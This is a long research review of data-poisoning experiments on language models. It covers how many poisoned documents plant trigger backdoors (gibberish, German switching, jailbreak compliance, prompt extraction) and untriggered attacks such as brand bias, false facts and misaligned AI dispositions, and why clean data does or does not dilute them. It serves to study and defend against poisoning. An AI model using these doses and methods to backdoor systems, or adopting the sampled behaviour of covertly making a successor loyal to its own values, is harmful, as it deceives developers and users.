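Souly and colleagues accept that the effects of model size and clean data could be offsetting each other. Their runs with half and double data partly separate the two. At a fixed size of 600 million or 2 billion parameters, four times as much clean text made little difference. Results were also similar for the 600-million-parameter model with double data and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data, which differ in size but were trained on similar amounts of text, about 24 billion and 20 billion tokens.

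So there is no sign of a large dilution effect that larger models offset. But a fourfold range is narrow. In the erosion example from the theory section, the response barely changed over a tenfold range before collapsing. Even the doubled data is only about 40 tokens per parameter, and many developers now train small models on far more.

### Switching language in a half-trained model

Souly and colleagues ran experiments that took less compute on Pythia, an open family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three unusual words. This requires the model to produce coherent text in another language, whereas the gibberish backdoor only requires incoherent output.

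The experiments planted gibberish and unprompted German because both are abnormal at every stage of training and can therefore be measured during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be tested until post-training has taught the model to refuse them, because a base model continues harmful text with more harmful text anyway. Anyone trying to measure planted hostility in a base model would face the same difficulty.

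In runs of 300 training steps, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. At the same number of poisoned samples, the 0.1% run had trained on about 50 times as much clean text as the 5% run, yet their attack success rates were similar. The amount of clean training before the first poisoned sample also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches. With the learning rate held equal, all three had a strong backdoor after four batches.

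Four full batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, although the behaviours differ. Training also took more poisoned samples in total to make the backdoor work when they filled half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues guess that learning the backdoor requires a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so extra samples in the same step are partly wasted.

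This guess fits how the Adam optimiser rescales updates, since a batch with hundreds of poisoned samples may move the relevant parameters only slightly further than a batch with one. If a few hundred poisoned documents were scattered through a web corpus, almost all would fall in separate batches, so the number of training steps that included one would be about the same as the number of documents. The constant in these experiments could therefore be the number of poisoned updates rather than the number of documents.

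A fine-tuning experiment by Clarke and colleagues gave a partly different result. They taught Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. About 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough. But when the average batch held less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor. The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues were almost certainly below that density, and they showed no such weakening. The difference may be due to a weaker signal in Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German and contained no German.

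### Near-misses and forgetting

A high score on triggered inputs doesn't show that a model has learned the exact trigger, because it might switch language after any odd-looking phrase. Souly and colleagues therefore tested strings that resembled the trigger. The poisoned models never switched on ordinary inputs, and they mostly carried on in English after the similar strings. Batches made up entirely of poisoned data produced a less precise backdoor, which the similar strings set off more often, but a little further training on clean text quickly made it precise again.

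In the small model, training on clean text shifts the effect from shared features to the trigger, and something similar may have happened here. Clean documents contain strange words without a switch to German, so training on them would discourage the model from switching in response to strange words in general, but not in response to the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't test this interpretation.

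Clean training also weakened the response to the exact trigger, though much more slowly. Attack success gradually fell over at least 1,700 steps on clean text alone, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The rate of decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare and drew no conclusion about why. In another run, which received five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered attack success by about the same amount.

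Clean text would hardly ever contain the trigger, so this decline is much more likely to be erosion than competition. Part (a) of the usual explanation therefore cannot be exactly true for a corpus of any size. The practical effect may be small. In the 13-billion-parameter run, the average gap between poisoned documents was about a billion tokens, or roughly 500 Pythia steps, and a slowly fading association would mostly survive until the next document. Logarithmic forgetting is also more gradual than the exponential shrinkage in the small model. But spreading the same 250 documents over a corpus a hundred times larger would widen the gaps to about 100 billion tokens, far longer than any stretch of clean training in these experiments.

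### Fine-tuning with a hundredfold range of clean data

Fine-tuning experiments cover the widest range of clean data at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples accounted for nearly all the variation in attack success. The German backdoor gave a similar result in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

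They also searched for formulas that would summarise the results. For Llama, the best simple one was

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a given success rate, β grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is very slow growth indeed. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula for the Pythia experiments had no dependence on dataset size at all. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so these are summaries of the tested range and not a basis for extrapolating to trillions of tokens.

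Training settings mattered much more than clean data. Raising the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In the small model, this corresponds to a change in η, the speed of learning. The figure of 250 documents should likewise be read as specific to the behaviour and training recipe tested.

The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, later clean fine-tuning brought the attack success rate close to zero. Twenty poisoned examples could plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The clean examples had made the model harder to poison, which neither the learning curve nor the competing-evidence account predicts. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it.

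For each harmful request with the trigger, the Llama datasets had one without it, which the model learned to refuse. The remaining clean examples were ordinary instructions. Using a hundred times as many of these added no harmful requests and no cases where a refusal followed the trigger. An explanation based on competing evidence would predict this result, but so would any theory in which unrelated text has no effect.

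The Llama experiment provides some evidence that simplicity is not the whole explanation. Complying with a harmful request takes a full, relevant answer, yet Llama learned to comply after a rare trigger from only dozens of poisoned examples, and that number barely grew with the size of the dataset. However, Llama had already learned from its earlier training how to answer such requests. The poisoned examples only had to teach it not to refuse, which may be simple to learn even though the answers are complex.

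### Post-training, other behaviours and replication

Souly and colleagues tested only a small-scale imitation of post-training, on the German backdoor. They fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%, and for Pythia the fine-tuning cut it almost to zero.

These examples opposed the behaviour rather than its association with the trigger, so they might suggest that competing evidence can weaken a backdoor even when it doesn't contain the trigger. If so, counting only clean documents that contain the trigger would understate the competing evidence. But ordinary clean fine-tuning also weakened the Llama backdoor, so the opposing content may not have caused the weakening here.

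Anthropic limits its finding that the number of documents needed is nearly constant to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours, and that caution seems justified. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour behind a rare string and then applied full post-training. The backdoor worked on only about 1% of prompts with either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment changed both the behaviour and the later training, so it does not show which change raised the number of documents needed.

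No other group appears to have published a replication of the from-scratch runs. The closest is *SilentCall*, which fine-tuned models and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. Its experiments included datasets with more poisoned examples than clean ones, which Souly and colleagues never tried. Of the 27 backdoored models from such datasets, 20 also misbehaved on more than 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with 5 of the other 36 backdoored models. So adding clean data didn't prevent the backdoor, but having too little of it made models more likely to misbehave without the trigger.

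### Ordinary uses of the trigger

Souly and colleagues did not vary how often the trigger appears in clean text, so it is still an inference that so few documents were enough because there was no competing evidence, though this is the obvious explanation. They also did not test 250 documents of gibberish without a trigger. That test would show whether a few hundred examples can make a behaviour as simple as gibberish spread to ordinary inputs, where explanations based on competing evidence and on simplicity predict different results.

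A direct test of competing evidence would keep one trigger and k = 250 poisoned documents, and add m clean documents in which normal text follows the same trigger. By the formula k/(k + m), the model should show the behaviour after 50% of triggers when m is 250, 9% when m is 2,500 and 1% when m is 25,000. A backdoor that stayed at full strength with 25,000 clean documents would be strong evidence against the usual explanation. The test would be an inexpensive addition to a design like the Pythia one, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have published it for a text model.

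The closest experiment is in *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), which poisoned the pretraining data of an 800-million-parameter language model that reads DNA in six-letter tokens. It tested three triggers, each a short DNA sequence meant to set off a fixed continuation. Two worked nearly every time once poison reached about 1% of the training data. The third, a two-token sequence based on a common genetic motif, never worked, even at 2%.

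The last token of the trigger that failed was the third most common in the corpus, with about 31 million occurrences. For every poisoned example, the model saw that token about 1,150 times in clean data, compared with roughly 220 and 250 times for the last tokens of the triggers that worked. Koilakos and colleagues conclude that the common token's ordinary continuations overwhelmed the planted one. As support, they replaced one trigger token at a time and measured how much a clean model's prediction changed. For the failed trigger, changing the last token altered the prediction 2.8 times as much as changing the first, which suggests that the model was mostly ignoring the rest of the trigger.

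However, this is far from a controlled test of competing evidence, because the triggers differed in length and content as well as in how frequent their last tokens were. Koilakos and colleagues also removed exact copies of the triggers from the clean data, so none of the three complete sequences had competing examples there. The difference in last-token frequency is also too small to explain the outcome by itself. If the model had responded to the last token alone, the harmful share within that context would have been about 0.09% for the trigger that failed and about 0.4% for the others, and all three should have failed.

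The two successful triggers must have worked because the model responded to more than their last token. Results from a second DNA model support this. That model reads one letter at a time, so the last token of any trigger is one of four very common letters, yet a nearly identical version of the failed trigger worked in almost every test. The same problem with phrases came up in the two-parameter model. Whether a model treats the whole sequence as a distinct feature may depend on how it divides up its input.

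## Memorisation experiments: when more clean data does weaken a rare item

Memorisation experiments show that after a model has read a passage from an obscure novel a few times, it remembers the passage less well the more other text it reads. Web pages hardly ever contradict such a passage, so competing evidence can't be the only thing that weakens what a model has learned. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents can install a backdoor however much clean text the model reads.

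### The same passages in two corpora

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on the plain corpus and another on the corpus with extra texts inserted. The insertions included book passages, Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions with their answers. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and they removed web documents that matched the insertions to keep these counts accurate. Both corpora received the same insertions, which made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

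Some tests measured the probability a model gave to an inserted text, and others measured whether it could pick out or generate a missing detail. On nearly all of them, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on an item's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Two corpus sizes are too few to establish that, but the experiment shows that unrelated text can weaken memorisation of an item even when nothing contradicts it.

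At the highest dose there may have been little weakening to see. One test compares inserted passages with similar passages the model never read. Its score is the chance that the model gives the inserted one the higher probability, so 0.5 is guesswork. These are the scores for passages from little-read books, after training on 500 billion tokens:

| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
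|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 256 copies, about the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, the test separates the passages almost perfectly even in the larger corpus. A score that high could hide some weakening, but the two studies conflict less at that number of copies than their headline findings suggest.

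Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end. Memorisation was stronger when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout training.

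### Larger models offset larger corpora

The table also shows that the larger model scores the same with 16 copies as the smaller one does with 64. An advantage this large could offset dilution when the model and corpus grow together.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted some benchmark questions into the training data and measured how much better a model did on those than on questions it had never seen. With the training data fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question gave a 124-million-parameter model an advantage of 5 percentage points and a 1.6-billion-parameter model an advantage of 20. Adding clean text reduced the advantage. With twelve copies of each question, the 124-million-parameter model had an 18-point advantage when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual number, and no detectable advantage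 when it trained on 300.

They then increased model and corpus together, at 20 tokens per parameter. The advantages, in percentage points, were:

| Model parameters | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 6 | 15 | 38 | 54 |
| 350 million | 11 | 25 | 44 | 51 |
| 774 million | 16 | 32 | 44 | 47 |
| 1.6 billion | 16 | 30 | 40 | 43 |

The decline in the last column is mostly a ceiling effect, because every model answered about 95% of those questions correctly, while the larger models did better on unseen questions. At lower doses, a fixed number of copies worked at least as well in the larger models, even though their corpora were up to thirteen times as large as those of the smaller ones. Increasing model size along with corpus size can therefore hide a real dilution effect.

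That cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data fourfold at two fixed model sizes and saw little sign of dilution.

### Forgetting between exposures

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how quickly the effect of training on a document once fades. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and swapped in new documents. From each closely matched pair of documents, they chose one at random to include and held out the other. They compared the result with the developer's own run, which used otherwise identical data.

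Training on a document once made the model assign it a slightly higher probability. That effect had fallen to 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates of about 2 million tokens each, to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. This forgetting was almost undetectable in the finished model, because documents from early in the run, when the learning rate was high, had a larger initial effect, which roughly offset the longer time they had to fade. Testing only final models can therefore miss substantial forgetting.

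Souly and colleagues' results suggest that backdoors do not fade at this rate in models of every size. If they did, the average poisoned document would retain about 59% of its peak effect at the end of the smallest model's 12-billion-token run, but at most about 21% at the end of the largest model's 260-billion-token run. The largest model would then have needed nearly three times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Since 100 were too few for the smallest, 250 would have been too few for the largest, but 250 were enough.

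One possible reason is that larger models forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions four times each into half-trained OLMo models, then continued training on clean text. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 17 percentage points from the insertions and lost 87% of that gain over the next 25,000 updates. When they stretched the 1-billion-parameter model's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, it closely matched the larger model's curve. If forgetting time and corpus size both grow in proportion to model size, the same fraction of each document's effect survives at every scale.

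Forgetting is also compatible with the results of the runs at a fixed model size. By Banaei and colleagues' figures, going from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens would lower the average surviving effect from about 73% to 45%. That would raise the number of poisoned documents needed by roughly 60%, for example from 140 to 225, a rise too small to detect with the three doses that Souly and colleagues tested. These rough calculations assume that a backdoor fades as the effect of ordinary documents does, but they show how a near-constant result could occur despite considerable forgetting.

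How much a model forgets depends partly on its training settings. Bordt and colleagues' models forgot faster with higher weight decay, although forgetting always outpaced the shrinking of the parameters and occurred even without weight decay. Wei and colleagues used the same weight decay and the same range of learning rates for both corpora. Under Bordt and colleagues' formula, a change to the parameters at the start of training would keep about a third of its size by the end of the shorter run and about 0.5% by the end of the longer one. Some of the dilution Wei and colleagues measured may therefore come from the number of training steps rather than the content of the extra text.

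Fresh text does contribute to forgetting, though. When Bordt and colleagues replaced it with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. The models also remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, and poisoned documents at random positions come fairly close to an even spread.

A rare trigger might also fade more slowly than ordinary text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) explains forgetting as interference between items in a shared memory, which grows with the overlap between their internal representations. In its experiments, new facts about random identifiers overlapped little with facts about real entities, and a million of them reduced the model's existing knowledge by no more than 4 percentage points. Because overlap is symmetric, ordinary text should also do little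 damage to an association with a strange string. This is an inference from fine-tuning, but Bordt and colleagues also warn that random strings may not follow their forgetting curves. Such an association can still fade, as the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues did under clean training.

The effect of extra text also depends on its content. In Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, unrelated instructions weakened a backdoor, but clean examples of the same task strengthened it. Their model never answered in German when trained on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers alone. Adding 100,000 clean lists made it answer in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger.

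### One association or many facts

The 250 poisoned documents all repeated the same association, while 250 ordinary documents may contain 250 different facts. Banaei and colleagues found that between 1 and 32 copies, the gain in a document's log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. A fact that appears once gets only the gain from one copy, which was rarely enough to tell whether the model had been trained on a given document.

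The results also suggest that a model's learning of what documents have in common builds up across them. Most of the inserted tokens came from scientific papers, and the model also assigned higher probability to papers it had never trained on. This increase was nearly twice the additional increase for papers it had trained on. Poisoned documents share the trigger and what follows it, so the model can learn this shared part from all of them, even if it forgets everything else they contain.

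Repetition alone isn't enough. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions 144 times early in the training of their smallest model. After about 100 tokens of clean text per parameter, the model did no better on those questions than on unseen ones. An experiment with synthetic biographies used even more repetition, and that also failed.

### Facts that a model never learns

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of invented people. Each biography contained five facts, such as a birth date and an employer. They varied the biographies' share of the training tokens and tested whether models could complete the facts.

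A 70-million-parameter model, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of them when they made up 25% or less of the mixture. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model given 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost none of them.

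Gu and colleagues explain this through limited capacity. They treat a fully trained model as if it were packing a knapsack, spending each unit of capacity where it lowers the average penalty most. Storing a fact is worth more if the fact comes up often. Learning general patterns in web text is worth a lot to a small model and progressively less to a larger one. Below a certain frequency, every unit of capacity is better spent on web text, so the model stores none of the facts, however long it trains. The theory predicts

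threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α + 1)

where M is the size of the model and α describes how quickly its penalty on web text falls with size. Experiments gave an exponent of 1.15, against a prediction of 1.28. The explanation also led to a surprising remedy, which was to throw biographies away. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56% of them at the same overall share, each one appeared more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%.

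Clean data can weaken a rare item without contradicting it. The web documents did not give different birth dates for the invented people, but they took up space in the model that could have stored the original dates.

### Whether capacity explains the constant number

The threshold is a frequency, so at a fixed model size the number of appearances needed grows in proportion to the corpus. But if the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the fall in the threshold for larger models nearly cancels the growth of the corpus. With the measured exponent, the number needed changes as M^(−0.15), so it would fall by a little over a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The capacity theory is therefore another possible explanation for a near-constant count, although Gu and colleagues do not make this connection.

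However, limited capacity doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough. If capacity had set the requirement, four times the data at a fixed model size would have raised it from more than 100 documents to more than 400, and 250 would not have worked.

More likely, the poisoned documents appeared often enough that model capacity did not matter. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each appeared two to three times per billion tokens. Extrapolating from that figure with the measured exponent gives a threshold of about once per 20 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model, while Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens. The same calculation for their 600-million-parameter model suggests that 250 documents would fall below the threshold in a corpus of around 140 billion tokens, but they trained that model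 on no more than 24 billion.

A simple backdoor may need even less capacity than this suggests, because a trigger is a single rule, while biographies contain many independent facts. The rule can improve predictions for several tokens after each trigger, but probably not for all of the gibberish, since the model can predict that more will follow after seeing a few random tokens. A more complex behaviour could take more capacity, which is one way simplicity could affect the number of documents needed.

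### Exact recall and crude changes in output

Souly and colleagues accepted any gibberish from their models, but memorisation tests often require an exact continuation, which takes more exposure. In Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies. *Position* (2026) reviews memorisation research and similarly concludes that verbatim recall needs substantial repetition, and that many apparent cases of recall after one exposure are reconstructions of common templates.

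This helps explain why a few hundred documents are enough to teach a model the gibberish backdoor. It doesn't explain why the number needed stays nearly constant, because dilution and forgetting also appear in probabilities, the more sensitive measure. A pass mark could hide partial weakening in the finished models, but it can't explain why Souly and colleagues' training curves overlap.

### What remains of part (a)

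A model learns an association more easily when no evidence competes with it, but it can still forget the association or lose it to competition for capacity. Part (a) of the usual explanation therefore needs a condition. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor can stay roughly fixed while the model grows with its corpus, or while the corpus is small enough for poisoned documents to recur before their effects fade. The number should start to rise when developers train a small model on far more text.

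Such models already exist. OLMo 2 1B had trained on 4 trillion tokens, or thousands per parameter, before the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated. The poisoning runs that started from scratch used at most about 40 tokens per parameter. In OLMo's corpus, 250 evenly spread poisoned documents would be 16 billion tokens apart. By Banaei and colleagues' measurements, an ordinary document would lose more than 60% of its effect over that distance. A poisoning run with as many tokens per parameter as OLMo would test the condition directly. If 250 documents still planted a backdoor in that run, associations with rare triggers would have to be much more durable than ordinary memories.

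## Pretraining experiments without a trigger

To test part (b) of the usual explanation, researchers have to plant a behaviour that has no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a year before the 250-document result, and they also ran triggered attacks in the same set-up. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned conversations between a user and an assistant made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data.

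### Four attacks in one set-up

Three of the attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (a way to steal private instructions) or comply with a harmful request (jailbreaking). The fourth attack had no trigger. Its conversations covered 100 comparisons and always favoured the same side in each. Half were about products, such as HP printers over Epson printers, and half were about facts, such as the false claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Zhang and colleagues then asked the model new questions about the same comparisons and checked whether it gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the planted side.

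After post-training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The prompt-repeating backdoor also persisted, as did a consistent bias towards the planted preferences and false facts. The jailbreak backdoor did not persist, even though it had a trigger and 100 million tokens of poisoned data.

Only one of the two backdoors survived, and the complexity of the behaviour is a more likely explanation than competing evidence. Ordinary text would hardly ever contain either trigger, and post-training opposed both behaviours, since it rewarded coherent answers as well as safe ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had only 5% of a full training run, were too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. The trigger still affected responses after post-training, but it often turned them into broken text.

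They tested poisoning rates below 0.1% only for the gibberish attack, which still worked after post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens. At that rate, the gibberish attack used 1 million tokens to teach one association. The untriggered attack used 100 million tokens to teach 100 comparisons, or about 1 million each, so the difference in rates doesn't show that an untriggered attack needs a hundred times as much poison.

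### Brand preferences at three rates

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested an untriggered attack at lower rates. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with poison at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens, and also estimated how often comments planted on websites survive filtering. Each poisoned model was trained on planted text about one pair of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna.

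For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, then trained models on 40 of them and tested the models on the other 20. The score is how often a model prefers the answer naming the favoured company to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%, so ordinary web text had given them almost no preference.

Graf and colleagues report the poison as a rate. But they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so multiplying gives the absolute amount. The amounts below are a calculation from their figures, not a result they state. The last column shows how many percentage points the poisoned model scored above a clean model of the same size, before any fine-tuning:

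| Poisoned tokens | Model parameters | Poisoning rate | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 |
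| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

In the other five conditions, with 5.2 million to 52 million poisoned tokens, the shift levelled off at between 18.7 and 20.7 points.

The shift follows the absolute amount of poison much more closely than the rate. At a constant rate of 0.001%, it nearly quadrupled between the smallest and largest models. With similar amounts of poison (260,000 to 284,000 tokens), it was about 10 points in both cases, although one corpus was eleven times the size of the other. The match isn't perfect, since the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points with 600,000 tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 11 with 520,000. But differences of a few points may not mean much with three pairs and 20 test questions for each.

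This attack has no planted trigger, yet its effect seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, which part (b) might appear to rule out. However, model size and corpus size rise together in these runs, so the increase in model size could be masking the effect of dilution, as in the memorisation experiments.

The likely reason for the result is that a pair of brand names is itself a narrow context. Very few web pages discuss whether Citroen is better than Renault, and the test questions all name both companies, so the names can act as a trigger. This explanation holds only if ordinary comparisons are rare in absolute terms. If they were common, their number would grow with the corpus, and by the formula k/(k + m) the shift would depend on the rate. Graf and colleagues did not count them. Their rarity is plausible for Citroen and Renault, but less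 so for Boeing and Airbus.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points and the largest kept 2.6 of its 19.0. Without labels marking the planted text as a conversation, the largest model kept none of the effect. This is a little surprising, because Bordt and colleagues found that larger models forget more slowly. However, their models trained on more web text after the planted text, while the models in this study trained on instruction data.

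### How far a planted belief spreads

Graf and colleagues tested only questions that closely resembled the poisoned text. *Misinformation Without Triggers* tested whether a planted belief spreads beyond such questions, using models that were already pretrained. It added 1,000 statements for each target country that named the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, all eight models then preferred the wrong capital at least 95.8% of the time.

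In a guessing game, the same models answered yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a group of four cities, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a choice. That choice was the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements. The researchers also gave one 9-billion-parameter model a broad knowledge test, and it scored 0.3 points below its truthfully trained counterpart, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on false statements about capitals only partly carried over to other questions about capitals, and it did not make the 9-billion-parameter model generally unreliable.

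Beliefs can spread more easily within a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 100 passages of misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They then asked it about the fires with twelve prompts, ten of which did not mention arson. The model stated the arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.

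Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, gave small models plenty of evidence for both correct and wrong answers in the same context. He trained them from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters divided their probability almost evenly between right and wrong. When both solutions had the same length, the correct ones got 47% to 49%. The formula k/(k + m) predicts an even split when k equals m, so the result fits the formula but tests only one point on the curve.

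Random errors did slightly worse. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, with the remaining 41% spread over every wrong answer the generator could have produced. Smaller models showed no such preference, and one simple false rule also did somewhat worse, for reasons Krestnikov cannot explain. The result still suggests that harmful documents may count fully as evidence in a context if they agree with each other, and slightly less if each is wrong in its own way.

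### Teaching a model how AI systems behave

A preference between two carmakers is very different from hostility or deceit. The closest test of a real disposition is by Tice and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on another 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining.

They measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that cast the model as an AI system and offered it two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the official specification or secretly loyal to the current model's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models wrote thousands of documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI system takes one of the two actions. The remaining questions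 came from textbooks and had no such documents, so they test whether the effect generalises to held-out topics.

One model trained on documents about misaligned AI systems, at about 1% of its tokens throughout training. Another trained on the same dose of documents about aligned ones. A third had no added documents, and a blocklist removed most text about AI from its corpus. Tice and colleagues also tried adding documents late, either only in midtraining or in a final stretch of 1 billion tokens, half of which were the added documents. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last column is for article questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

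| Training data | Article questions | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Misaligned documents in the final stretch | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 |
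| Aligned documents in the final stretch | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The third row is mixed evidence for part (b). About 5.5 billion tokens of text about treacherous AI systems raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points, and did not raise it on held-out topics, as one would expect if the rest of the corpus outweighed that text. But the same number of tokens from aligned documents cut the rate by 36 points, and almost all of this effect carried over to the held-out topics.

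### Whether outvoting can explain the results

A simple calculation shows how badly the two effects fit together. Suppose that only part of the corpus bears on how the model thinks an AI system would act, and that this part favours the misaligned action 45% of the time, which matches the unmodified model. Adding documents equal to 1% of the whole corpus then shifts the balance by an amount that depends on how large the relevant part is:

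| Text that counts as evidence | Prediction with misaligned documents | Prediction with aligned documents |
|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | 45% | 44% |
| The 9.3% that the blocklist flagged | 50% | 40% |
| 0.26% of the corpus | 89% | 9% |
| *Observed* | *51%* | *9%* |

No single estimate of the amount of competing evidence explains the effects of both the misaligned and the aligned documents. If the whole corpus counts as competing evidence, neither set should have made a visible difference. If only text about AI counts, the prediction for the misaligned documents is about right, but the aligned documents should have had a far smaller effect. Their large downward effect fits only if the competing evidence is a tiny amount of text, perhaps the documents in which an AI system faces this sort of decision, but then the misaligned documents should have had an equally large effect.

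The results for models that received misaligned documents late are even harder to explain by outvoting. The models in the third and fourth rows trained on the same misaligned documents in midtraining, but the third-row model had already trained on 5 billion tokens of them. The fourth-row model saw far less misaligned text but ended up much more misaligned, at 67% against 51%. Tice and colleagues noticed that the model with misaligned documents throughout became substantially less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of those documents hadn't changed, and they have no explanation for the drop.

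The weak upward effect is therefore poor evidence for part (b). Each condition had only one run, so something odd about that run might have caused the effect. The measure is also crude. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unmodified model's 45% could reflect inconsistent answers about AI systems more than any stable view of them.

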